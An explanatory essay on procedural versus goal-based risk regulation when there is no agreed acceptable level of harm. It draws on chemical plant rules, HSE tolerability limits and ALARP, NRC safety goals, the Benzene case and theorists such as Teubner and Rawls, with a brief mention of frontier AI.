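# Procedural Rules for Governing Risk Without an Agreed Acceptable Level of Harm

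## What does it mean to regulate procedures instead of goals?

Procedural regulation governs how an organisation makes and reviews its decisions. The regulator tells a firm how to assess a danger, who must take part, what to record and when to reassess it, but leaves the result to the firm. American chemical plants and meat processors have worked under such rules since the 1990s, and legislators have more recently applied them to artificial intelligence.

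Regulating procedures is clearly appealing where a firm knows its own dangers better than any inspector could. It is less clearly suited to a field where people disagree about what the rules are for, and especially about how much harm to accept. A procedural rule can require a company to estimate the chance of a disaster, but someone still has to decide whether that chance is low enough, and most of the difficulty is in that decision.

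This approach has many names. Gilad (2010), in *It runs in the family*, groups systems-based regulation, enforced self-regulation, management-based regulation, principles-based regulation and meta-regulation into one family. In all of them, the regulator lets each organisation fit the rules to its own circumstances and holds it to account for the system of control it builds.

### Three rules for one chemical plant

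Some plants in the United States make organic chemicals, including toxic and explosive ones. Federal agencies regulate these plants in several ways at once, and their permanent rules are compiled in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Some pipes in the plant end in a valve with nothing beyond it, and vapour can leak out there. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards* (1994) for open-ended valves and lines require the operator to fit each one with a cap, a plug, a blind flange (a solid plate that closes off the end of a pipe) or a second valve, and to keep it sealed except when fluid has to flow or during maintenance or repairs. An operator who chooses the second valve must close the one on the process side first. The rule exempts lines that would become an explosion hazard if capped, and emergency shutdown lines that open automatically. An inspector can check most of this by walking along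 the pipes. Nobody at the plant has to ask how much leakage is tolerable. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered that question, it did so when it wrote the rule.

The plant also has vents, through which waste gas leaves the process. For the vents that need control, the Code of Federal Regulations (1994) requires the operator to cut the organic hazardous air pollutants in the gas by 98 percent by weight or to 20 parts per million by volume. With some restrictions, the operator can do this by burning the gas, recovering the chemicals from it, or combining the two. The limits are much stricter for vents that carry ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, at 99.9 percent or less than 1 part per million. Like most real regulations, this one mixes approaches. It also lets the operator send most kinds of vent gas to a flare, a prescribed device, as an alternative to meeting the numerical limits.

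Against explosions and large toxic releases the plant works under a rule of another sort, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, adopted it in 1992. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, trace it to the accident of 1984 at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. The duty runs roughly as follows:

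1. The employer compiles written information on the chemicals, the technology and the equipment.
2. A team analyses what could go wrong, by a recognised method such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. At least one member must know the particular process, and one must know the method. The team has to cover earlier incidents, human factors, the siting of the facility and the consequences if safety controls fail.
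3. The employer resolves the team's recommendations, documents how, and draws up a written schedule for the work.
4. The employer writes operating procedures and certifies every year that they are current.
5. At least every five years a team updates the analysis and confirms that it still matches the process.

Employers must also consult their employees on the analysis and let them see it. These steps are demanding, and a plant can break the law at any of them. But the provisions on hazard analysis give no figure for how improbable an explosion must be before the plant may run. The employer must "identify, evaluate, and control the hazards", and a qualitative evaluation of the possible effects on workers is enough.

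Coglianese and Lazer have a simple scheme for telling such rules apart. They divide the activity of any organisation into planning, acting and output, where output includes pollution and injuries as well as goods for sale. A regulator who orders a cap on a valve intervenes at the acting stage, and they call this technology-based regulation. The 98 percent limit intervenes at the output stage. It is performance-based regulation, which fixes a measurable result and leaves the means to the firm. The duty to analyse hazards intervenes at the planning stage and is management-based regulation, which obliges firms to plan for a public goal and usually to carry out the plan. (Usually, because some legislatures stop at the plan. Massachusetts makes firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals draw up plans for using less, and does not make them follow those plans.)

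Whichever stage the regulator picks, the purpose is to change the final outcome, even with management-based rules. OSHA still aims to prevent catastrophic releases, although it does not prescribe all the equipment or set a numerical limit. When Coglianese and Lazer recommend the approach, they likewise assume that government has a general understanding of its objective, even where it cannot measure progress towards it.

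### Formal, substantive and reflexive law

Legal theorists reached a related distinction in a different way. Gunther Teubner, in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), separates three kinds of law and uses a disputed contract to show the difference. His example is abstract, so suppose a warehouse worker has agreed to work nights for very low pay and now wants to get out of the contract.

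Under formal law, the court asks whether both sides understood and accepted the terms of the contract, so that there was a "meeting of the minds". If they did, the court upholds the contract without considering its effects on the worker or anyone else.

Under substantive law, a legislature or a court judges whether the outcome is fair. It may set a minimum wage, or replace the clause on night work with a better one. The state enforces its own view of what the contract should contain.

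Reflexive law is Teubner's own term for law that sets how decisions are organised and made but leaves their content to the participants. The lawmaker's concern is whether the bargaining is fairly structured. For example, a legislature might give a union the right to negotiate, so that it meets the employer on more equal terms, and might require both sides to consider the effects on outsiders. The parties can then agree on whatever they like, including very low pay. Teubner saw this kind of law emerging from the troubles of the welfare state, whose detailed interventions he thought a complex society could no longer absorb.

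Under reflexive law, lawmakers deliberately intervene in the distribution of power between the parties and expect better agreements to follow, which makes it different from plain deregulation. They give up the right to say which agreement is correct. Under formal law, the court accepts the existing distribution of power, and a worker with no alternatives signs whatever the employer offers.

At the chemical plant, the cap on the valve and the limit on the vent are both substantive law in this sense, since the EPA decided what has to happen. The hazard analysis looks more like reflexive law because it consists largely of norms about who does what, in what order and with what record. But the resemblance is limited, because the plant's managers may not decide that explosions are acceptable, however well they carry out the analysis, while Teubner's bargainers may reach any agreement they like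 once the bargaining conditions are fair.

Procedural rules and bargains also differ in who takes part. A bargain has at least two sides, and either can refuse to sign. OSHA requires the employer to consult employees about the analysis, but the employer still decides. The paragraph on participation covers employees and their representatives, not nearby residents. So a rule can be procedural and still leave the decision with a single party. The defense that such a rule lets the affected people work things out among themselves holds only if those people take part.

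### Acceptable level and residual risk

So far "how much harm" has been a loose phrase, but safety engineers define risk more exactly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety in technical standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. An acceptable level of risk is then the combination of probability and severity that a decision-maker treats as low enough to proceed.

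An acceptable level of harm has to specify both severity and probability. Suppose the limit covers only severity, such as "no accident that kills ten people". Read literally, it would close every plant where such an accident is conceivable. Read as a ban on accidents that the managers expect, it would close none. If the limit covers only probability, such as one accident in 1,000 years, a burned hand would count the same as a disaster on the scale of Bhopal.

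Multiplying the two and looking only at the average does not help much either. One death every 100 years and 100 deaths at once every 10,000 years both come to 0.01 deaths a year:

1/100 × 1 = 1/10,000 × 100 = 0.01

A town might well tolerate the former and refuse the latter, and it would not be making an arithmetical error.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. Suppose engineers estimate that a certain release would kill ten people and would happen about once in 1,000 years of operation. They install a relief system, and the estimate falls to once in 50,000 years. The residual risk is then a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of a release that kills ten people. More tests or better data could improve that estimate, but they cannot show whether the risk is low enough, because the acceptable level is not a quantity that engineers can estimate.

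In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation needs both procedures and a goal. It first sets criteria, including how much risk is acceptable. It then identifies the sources of risk, analyses likelihood and consequences, compares the result with the criteria, and mitigates until the risk is acceptable. Without a criterion for acceptable risk, people can still look for hazards, estimate them and reduce them, but they cannot tell when they have finished or whether they should have started the plant at all.

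A procedure can include a step in which someone writes down the criterion. American food law works partly this way. Meat and poultry processors must find the points in production at which they can eliminate a hazard, minimise it or reduce it to an acceptable level, and they must set a limit for each point. Coglianese and Lazer report that the firms choose those limits themselves, though they still break the law if they ship contaminated food. This procedure ensures that a level exists and that an inspector can read it, but it leaves the choice of level to the processor. Someone could therefore approve of the written record and still be dissatisfied with the choice.

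### Three situations

Whether any of this is a problem depends on what people already agree about. The same plant can illustrate three situations that should not be confused.

(a) People agree on the goal and its level but do not know how to reach it. Suppose the owner, the workers and the town all accept that the chance of a fatal release should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, but nobody knows which combination of valves, alarms and training would achieve this. A duty to analyse, plan and review is then a way to search for that combination. The search may fail, but everyone can agree on what would count as failure.

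(b) People agree on the goal in words, but not on its level. Everybody wants the plant to be safe, but the owner takes this to mean a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the families across the road take it to mean 1 in 10 million. The hazard analysis can reveal this difference, and may narrow it if one side had misunderstood the process. If a difference remains, someone has to choose a number or act as though there were one.

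(c) Some people reject the goal itself. Suppose the plant makes explosives for weapons that some townspeople think no one should produce. They object to the weapons, not to the relief system. To them, a safer plant is a more dependable supplier of something that should not exist, so no reduction in residual risk would answer their objection.

Here, a contested goal is one in situation (b) or (c), where those affected dispute its content or its required level. A goal that is merely hard to reach belongs in (a), as do many heated arguments about facts. For example, two engineers who put the chance of a release at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 may agree on what would be acceptable, and better evidence could in principle bring their estimates closer.

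The line between (b) and (c) can be unclear. A neighbour who demands zero risk seems to be asking for a very strict level of safety, which is (b), but is in practice asking for no plant, which is (c), because no operating plant has zero risk. People are also often tempted to present (b) as (a). A company that picks its own level of safety and then writes at length about how it will meet that level can make a dispute about ends look like an engineering problem.

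A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Observers often place such models in (b), because developers and governments say they want safety, but Ziosi and colleagues find that how much risk to accept is still an open problem in the field. Others place them in (c), because some people object to building ever more capable AI, whatever the safeguards.

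## Why is there often no agreed level of acceptable risk?

People have tried since at least the 1960s to find a level of risk that everyone could accept. The best-known early attempt treated this level as a fact about society that a researcher could infer from accident statistics. Later researchers concluded that someone has to choose it. Regulators in a few fields have chosen levels and published them as numbers, and those fields help explain why others have no agreed level.

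### Inferring the level from past behaviour

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, assumed that society reaches a roughly acceptable balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error. If so, past accident records would show how much risk people accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity. He also valued the benefits in money, using the average participant's spending for activities that people choose and the activity's contribution to a person's income for those that society imposes.

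Starr found that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They seemed to use the death rate from disease, about one per million person-hours, as a yardstick for other risks.

Suppose skiers run a risk of one in a million per hour. By Starr's ratio, people would accept about one in a billion per hour from an imposed technology with the same benefit. For someone who lives beside it day and night, this comes to about 1 in 114,000 a year:

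1/1,000,000,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 1/114,000

Starr applied his method to nuclear power. He counted about four deaths a year connected in any way with each million-kilowatt conventional power station. He took this figure as the balance that society had struck and used it as a criterion for reactors.

People do not necessarily accept the risks they put up with. A family beside a chemical plant may not know the risk, or may be unable to afford to move. Old accident rates also reflect what engineers could achieve and what risks employers could impose without consequences. The unit matters too, because flying looks much worse per hour than per mile. And driving to work may not be voluntary for someone with no bus.

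In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked volunteers to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The volunteers thought many of the existing risks were too high, which is a problem for a method that treats existing risks as accepted. They did tolerate more risk from activities they valued, and they cared whether a risk was voluntary. But they also cared whether it was familiar, whether they could control it and how much they dreaded it. Almost 40 years later, Americans still ranked risks in nearly the same order, and dread mattered even more.

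Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, drew on psychology, sociology and political science and doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold. A survey of risk perceptions can show why people react differently to two technologies with the same death rate, but it does not give a regulator an acceptable level of risk.

### People accept options, not risks

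In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) compared three methods of deciding how safe is safe enough. They developed the report into a book, *Acceptable Risk*, the following year.

One way to decide what risk is acceptable is to rely on professional judgment. An engineer draws on her training, her experience and the codes of her trade. She may know better than anyone how a valve fails, but she cannot work out from that how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a cheaper valve. She may also work for the company that has to pay for the better valve, which could bias her judgment.

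Another approach is to use precedent, judging new risks by those society already tolerates, as Starr's method does. This is quick and fairly consistent, but it carries old mistakes forward and offers little guidance on technologies that have no close precedent.

Finally, there is formal analysis, such as cost-benefit analysis. The analyst lists the options, estimates the consequences of each, assigns them values and calculates which option is best. This can make assumptions visible, at least to readers who can follow the calculation. But deciding what a death is worth, whose costs count and which options to include also requires value judgments.

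Fischhoff and colleagues found that none of the three approaches was adequate by itself or free of values. They also thought that the search for an acceptable level of risk was misconceived, because people accept options rather than risks, and each option brings some risk along with its costs and benefits.

The relief system in the earlier example cut the chance of a fatal release from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000 a year. Suppose it costs £40 million, and the town would rather keep its plant at 1 in 1,000 than see it close. If a supplier then offered the same system for £50,000, the town would reasonably refuse to live with 1 in 1,000. The danger and the town's values would be the same, but a better option would be available. If this is right, there is no universal acceptable level, because any fixed number will be too strict for some choices and too lax for others.

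Under this argument, a regulator can still forbid every option above a certain risk, and may have good reasons for doing so, such as protecting a minority who would bear the harm. But the regulator would then need to justify that limit separately, as a policy.

### What people disagree about

Suppose a chemical plant applies to double the chlorine it stores beside a town. Some of the argument will be about facts, such as how likely a deadly release is. But even if the company's engineer and the town's consultant settle on a figure, they may still disagree about values, since people do not treat all deaths as equally bad. According to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), there are no generally agreed weights for the death of a child compared with that of an elderly person, for death from a dreaded cause such as cancer, or for the fear of irreversible harm to future generations.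 (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain.)

The residents may also object to who bears the harm and who gains. People living nearest the tank bear most of the risk, while the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. A plan with a lower total risk could concentrate that risk on a single school. Some residents may think the tank is safe enough but object to the company deciding without them, and no estimate of the risk would resolve that objection.

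Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn drew a related distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002). In their terms, uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about how likely or how severe the harm is. Ambiguity means that people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data, including about whether the risk is acceptable. An engineer and a consultant who cannot settle on a release rate face uncertainty, while residents who agree on the rate but disagree about whether the tank's risk is acceptable face ambiguity.

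Klinke and Renn recommend responding to uncertainty with precaution, which means containing the technology, proceeding in reversible steps, monitoring the effects, and discussing with those involved how much caution is justified given its drawbacks. For ambiguity, they recommend a participatory discussion in which the affected groups and the public compare their values and look for an option they can support. Conventional risk management is enough where experts can estimate both likelihood and damage well and few people dispute what the results mean.

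The distinction explains why more research so often fails to end a dispute, but it is less helpful for understanding what happens when discussion fails. The residents may talk for a year and understand each other perfectly, and the company will still need a yes-or-no decision.

### The British limits

Some regulators have nevertheless given numbers for acceptable risk. In Britain this began with nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish its thinking on risk for discussion. HSE did so in 1988 and later extended the approach to the other hazards it regulates.

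HSE divides risks into three regions. It normally rules out any activity in the unacceptable region, whatever the benefits. In the tolerable region people live with the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that someone is controlling it properly. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are very low. HSE is careful to add that "tolerable" does not mean acceptable to everyone. Its main figures for fatal risks are these:

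| Boundary | Level per year |
|---|---|
| Between broadly acceptable and tolerable, for a worker or a member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death |
| Between tolerable and unacceptable, for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 risk of death |
| Between tolerable and unacceptable, for a worker | 1 in 1,000 risk of death |
| Limit for one accident that kills 50 or more people, at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 chance of the accident |

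The limit for workers is not demanding. Someone who worked for 40 years at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would have about a 4 percent chance of dying from it. HSE says the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". It derived them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. Hazards that dangerous also tend to arouse public concern, which often determines whether a risk is accepted before anyone applies the limit. These limits may therefore have been easy to agree on partly because they required few firms to change anything.

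HSE based its criterion for 50 deaths on a ministerial judgment about Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. In the 1970s and 1980s, HSE studied the danger that a cluster of industrial installations posed to people there. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. Starr also relied on precedent, but he had to infer society's acceptance from statistics, whereas HSE could use ministers' judgment of a particular risk.

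The criterion is also narrow, and HSE warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It applies to each site separately, so if 100 sites all ran exactly at the limit, the country could expect such an accident about once every 50 years. Enforcement is also limited. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-hazard sites, HSE states that its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning those that matter because many people could die at once. It asks companies to take the cheaper measures voluntarily.

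British planning advice treats the same risk differently depending on the options available. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a typical resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its upper limit for the public. HSE explains that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, while making an existing development safer costs much more.

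### The American nuclear goals

The NRC took another route in its policy statement *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986). It began with a goal in words, that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals. It then defined this as a fraction of the risks that Americans already ran:

- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
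- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

At the time, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans each year, so the first goal came to a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC also had a qualitative goal that the risk to society as a whole should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways to generate electricity.

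The NRC could look up the accident rate, but it had to choose the 0.1 percent, because no statistic shows that 0.1 percent is insignificant and 1 percent is not. The commissioners did not intend the goals to be the sole basis for licensing a plant. The goals are better described as a statement of how safe the NRC wanted reactors to be than as a limit each operator had to prove it met.

### The duty to keep reducing risk

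British law requires most firms to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", or, in the phrase engineers prefer, to make them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). These firms therefore never need to calculate whether they are below a limit.

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. As HSE quotes the judgment, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only by proving a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. Proving that the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk is not enough.

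HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* has a worked example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The estimated chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values the prevention of one death at £1,336,800, in 2003 prices. The value of preventing the deaths is then:

20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684

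The same calculation gives £2,072 for the permanent injuries, £512 for the serious ones and £15 for the slight ones. The total, £9,283, is the estimated benefit of removing the danger entirely. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend no more than that. Under the *Edwards* test it must be prepared to spend more, and HSE multiplies the benefit by a "disproportion factor". With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

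Suppose a device that would prevent the explosion costs £60,000, which is about 6.5 times the benefit. With a factor of 10, the company has to install it. With a factor of 5, it could refuse, because the ceiling would be about £46,000. If the explosion were really ten times as likely, the benefit would be about £93,000, and the device would be worth buying whichever factor was used. So whether the company has to install the device depends on an estimate of how likely the explosion is, which engineers can try to improve, and on a factor that expresses how strongly to favour safety.

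HSE has no formula for that factor, but holds that it should rise with the risk and otherwise depend on the circumstances. In HSE's example, the company would have to justify a factor below 10, and a factor above 10 is unlikely. The value placed on a death is also a judgment. In 2001 HSE doubled this value for cancer deaths because it believed people would pay more to avoid them, and it planned research to check this.

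In practice, few firms do this arithmetic. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, explains that inspectors usually compare a firm's controls with recognised good practice. HSE agrees what counts as good practice in discussion with employers, trade associations, unions, other government departments and safety professionals. HSE notes that a firm that follows good practice need not explicitly consider whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because those who established the practice will already have done so. A group of people therefore still judges what risk is acceptable, but does so in advance and for a whole class of workplaces.

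The duty therefore determines when a firm may stop reducing risk without first setting a level that is safe enough, so it can work where people cannot agree on a number. But it regulates how a firm carries out an activity and seldom whether the firm may do so, so it offers little to a resident who wants no chlorine beside the town.

### The Benzene case

In the United States, judges asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for something closer to a defined level of acceptable risk. Benzene, a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody had shown any exposure to a carcinogen to be safe, and that the law therefore required the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

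The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, and that OSHA had to find that existing exposure posed a significant risk before it could tighten a limit.

Stevens gave two examples to illustrate when a risk is significant. He said that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them to draw the line.

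The justices also disagreed about who should decide. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had avoided the hard choice between lives and costs by unconstitutionally passing it to the agency. The four dissenters thought that OSHA had acted within its powers and that the plurality had invented a requirement not in the statute.

OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the leukaemia risk. It has since used a judge's illustrative figure, one in a thousand over a working lifetime, as a benchmark for significant risk. Over 45 years of work, this is about 1 in 45,000 a year. HSE's upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, about 45 times higher. OSHA uses its figure to help show when it may regulate, while HSE uses its figure to mark when the work should normally stop. But someone who asked both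 agencies what risk to a worker is acceptable could still be given these two different numbers.

### What made these numbers possible

People who propose numerical limits for AI often take such fields as their model, so it matters what the fields had in common.

HSE and the NRC had data to work with. HSE could compare industrial risks with known death rates, and the NRC could define its goal as a fraction of those rates. Accident records were less useful for estimating the risk of disasters, since few reactors had ever melted down. HSE admits that some estimates of major accidents are only "a complex set of expert judgements", based on evidence such as the failure rates of components. But many components had failed often enough for engineers to count the failures.

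This was possible because the technology was bounded. A chemical plant has a fixed site, a list of substances and a limited number of ways to release them, so an analyst can estimate how many people are within a given distance. When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE recommends assuming that it will happen and considering only the consequences. A limit such as 1 in 5,000 a year is then of little use, because there is no credible estimate to compare with it.

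Data and boundaries help people tell whether a plant meets a limit, but each field still needed an accountable body with the authority to choose that limit. Ministers answered to Parliament for Canvey Island, OSHA had to defend its benzene limit in court, and the NRC's commissioners published their goals under their own name.

Each of these fields had an institution that could set a number even though some people still disagreed, and could change it later if those people persuaded enough others. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, did not drop their objections when the NRC settled on 0.1 percent, and many of them had never been arguing about the percentage.

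## Why might procedures suit contested goals?

People who will never agree on how much risk to accept may still agree on how to decide. A town that cannot agree on how safe its chemical plant should be might agree to use a public hearing, an expert panel or a vote, and to accept the result. This is the basic case for procedural rules when the goal is disputed. Writers on law, justice and health care have all defended versions of it, but their arguments rest on different assumptions, and some work only where people already agree on what they want.

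### What lawmakers cannot know

Teubner began with the limits of what lawmakers can know and control. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Modern society consists of partly independent fields, such as business, science, education and politics, and people in each field judge success in their own way. A company director may ask whether a safety valve pays for itself, while a chemist asks whether it works.
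2. To command a result in one of these fields, lawmakers need a model of how people there will respond. The fields are too complex for any model that a legislature or court could use.
3. If lawmakers issue detailed commands anyway, either the commands have little effect or they take effect by destroying valued ways of doing things. Teubner thought that this had happened in schools and welfare services.
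4. Nobody can coordinate all the fields from the centre, so the people in each field have to limit the harm they do to the others.
5. Lawmakers should therefore decide only who takes part in a decision, what powers they have and what steps they follow.

Teubner took much of this from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that each field must build restraints into its own way of working. Luhmann called this self-examination "reflexion", which helps explain the name "reflexive law".

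Teubner took from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas a reason for people to accept the results. Habermas argued that modern societies no longer have ultimate grounds, such as a shared religion, that everyone finds plausible for justifying political decisions. In his view, the way people reach a decision can still justify it, in particular if those concerned could discuss it on fair terms.

Teubner combined the two ideas. He thought that an organisation would examine its effects on others only if people could argue about them inside it, so he favoured democratic procedures within companies, schools and associations. His main aim was to make organisations sensitive to the harm they do to outsiders, rather than to equalise power or give individuals more of a say. On this view, residents get seats on the plant's safety committee because the managers would otherwise overlook the town, whether or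 not the residents have a right to decide.

The argument from ignorance and the argument from legitimacy support procedures in different circumstances. Lawmakers may not know how to run a safe plant even if the whole town agrees on what "safe" means. The argument from ignorance is strongest when there is such agreement, because the claim that managers will find a better answer than lawmakers assumes some measure of "better". Only the argument from legitimacy directly addresses a dispute about the goal. Teubner described his overall conclusion as a hypothesis that rested on speculative assumptions and still needed strong empirical tests.

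### When does a fair procedure make a result fair?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished cases by whether we can tell a right result from a wrong one without looking at the procedure that led to it. That distinction helps to separate these arguments.

Sometimes we can identify the right result independently of any procedure, and we also have a procedure that is certain to reach it. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. If several people should get equal slices of a cake, one of them can cut it and take the last slice. That person will cut equal slices to avoid ending up with a small one.

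More often we know what the right result would be but have no certain way to reach it. This is called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal court, for example, should convict the defendant only if she is guilty. The judge and jury may follow every rule of evidence and still convict an innocent person, and we can say this result is wrong.

Pure procedural justice has no separate standard for judging the result. If ten people each stake £10 on a fair draw, one leaves with £100 and nine leave with nothing. This result is fair as long as they all joined freely and nobody cheated. Rawls added that people must actually carry out the procedure. Nobody may take £10 from each of nine people on the grounds that a fair draw could have ended the same way.

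If the whole town accepts one limit on the risk, the chemical plant's hazard analysis is an imperfect procedure for meeting that limit. If the owner and the families across the road want different limits, they share no standard for judging the result. Defending the result only because the managers followed the rules is then an appeal to pure procedural justice, which puts far more weight on the procedure. Unlike the gamblers, who knew the stakes and could have kept their money, the families did not choose to take the risk.

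Rawls also described a mixed case, quasi-pure procedural justice, in which justice rules out some laws but often leaves a range of acceptable ones. Within that range, the just law is whichever one the legislature properly enacts. The British system for industrial risk looks a little like this, because HSE normally rules out risks above its upper limits, whatever the firm's procedures, and leaves more room for judgment below them.

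The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin tried to work out what a fair procedure would need where people disagree about principles. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), they considered insurers that have to refuse some treatments because they cannot pay for everything. People disagree about how much priority to give the sickest patients, and about when small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few. Daniels and Sabin thought that general theories of justice were too general to settle such cases. They proposed four conditions for a legitimate decision:

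1. The insurer publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs under a limited budget.
3. Patients can challenge a decision, and the insurer can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Someone, either a regulator or the insurers themselves, enforces the other conditions.

Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a cancer drug that costs £90,000 and extends life by three weeks on average. It explains that the same money would pay for 15 hip replacements at £6,000 each. A patient may think this is the wrong choice and still see that the reason is relevant, because she pays into the same fund and might need a new hip one day.

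This argument does not require an independent standard of the right allocation, although the condition on relevant reasons excludes some decisions, such as a refusal based on a patient's race. But it depends quite heavily on the shared fund, because the people who are refused may also benefit from the savings. The residents beside the chlorine tank get no such benefit from the plant's profit, so a published reason that appeals to that profit may be honest without giving them any reason to accept it.

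People may also agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). For example, one person wants to protect an endangered species because God created it, and another because it may be useful in medicine. They can vote for the same law without settling which of them is right. Sunstein thought judges and citizens often do this, and that it lets people live together without defeating each other's deepest beliefs.

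At the plant, the owner may want a new relief system to reduce his legal liability, and the families may want it to protect their children. They can agree to install it without sharing a theory of acceptable risk, as long as both want it. But if they disagree about whether the plant should operate at all, they have no agreement to leave incompletely theorised. Sunstein's argument therefore gives people a good reason to begin with particular decisions rather than general principles, but it helps less when those decisions are in dispute.

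### Thin and thick procedures

So far, "procedure" has meant anything from a comment form to a year of meetings. In *Proceduralising regulation*, Julia Black (2001) distinguishes thin proceduralisation, based on a liberal model of democracy, from thick proceduralisation, based on deliberation. Her account of the thick form starts from Habermas, but she argues that it must go beyond his work.

Almond (2015), in *Revolution Blues*, explains the difference between thin and thick procedures in more practical terms. Under a thin procedure, officials develop the goals and then invite interest groups to comment or submit evidence. The participants' preferences do not change, and the officials need not use what they hear. Under a thick procedure, the participants exchange reasons and try to reach a shared understanding. The debate must be truthful, open to everyone concerned and subject to later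 revision.

If the regulator drafts a permit for the chlorine tank, receives 300 letters and then decides, the procedure is thin. The regulator may learn something useful from the letters but still has to choose between the owner's level of risk and the families' level. A thick procedure would bring the parties together repeatedly and let them change the options as well as comment on them. Klinke and Renn's proposal for disputes about values, in which affected groups look for an option they can all support, is closer to a thick procedure.

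The thick form offers more to people who disagree about a goal because it might change what they want. It is also much harder to achieve. Almond points out that it takes a lot of money and time, that some views may be too far apart for people to reach a common understanding, and that groups with more social power find it easier to take part.

In the second part of *Proceduralising regulation*, Black also argues that differences in language and ways of arguing could block real communication even if everyone came to the meeting. For example, an engineer might say that a release will happen once in 50,000 years, and a mother might say that her daughter's school is 200 metres away. The engineer may think her remark is emotional and has no bearing on the estimate, while she may think the engineer is trying to change the subject. Neither has made a mistake by the standards they are used to, but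 they have not answered each other.

Black suggests that someone could mediate by translating between the participants, mapping their positions and helping to resolve disputes. She leaves open whether regulators can or should do this. A translator could help the engineer and the mother, but would also have some power over the result. If the translator records the mother's remark as "requests a lower release frequency", the engineer can respond to it, but the mother may have meant that nobody should put such a tank beside a school, however low the release frequency.

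### Do procedures replace rules or add to them?

Teubner hoped procedures would offer an alternative to detailed regulation. Blankenburg (1984), in *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, argued that they usually add to it. He thought legislators use procedural rules to enter fields they had not regulated before, especially where they do not yet know what to require. Committees and supervising agencies later fill the gaps with their own detailed rules. People who dislike a decision can also challenge it in court by arguing that someone broke the procedure, and the judges' rulings become precedents.

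Blankenburg supported this with Teubner's own examples. One was labour law, which organises collective bargaining and affects wages only indirectly. Blankenburg replied that workers, not legislators, started collective bargaining by forcing employers to the table through strikes and boycotts, often illegally, and that governments later tried to tame the conflict with legal procedures. When Parliament passed the Industrial Relations Act of 1971, British trade unions boycotted its procedures, and the Act did not survive.

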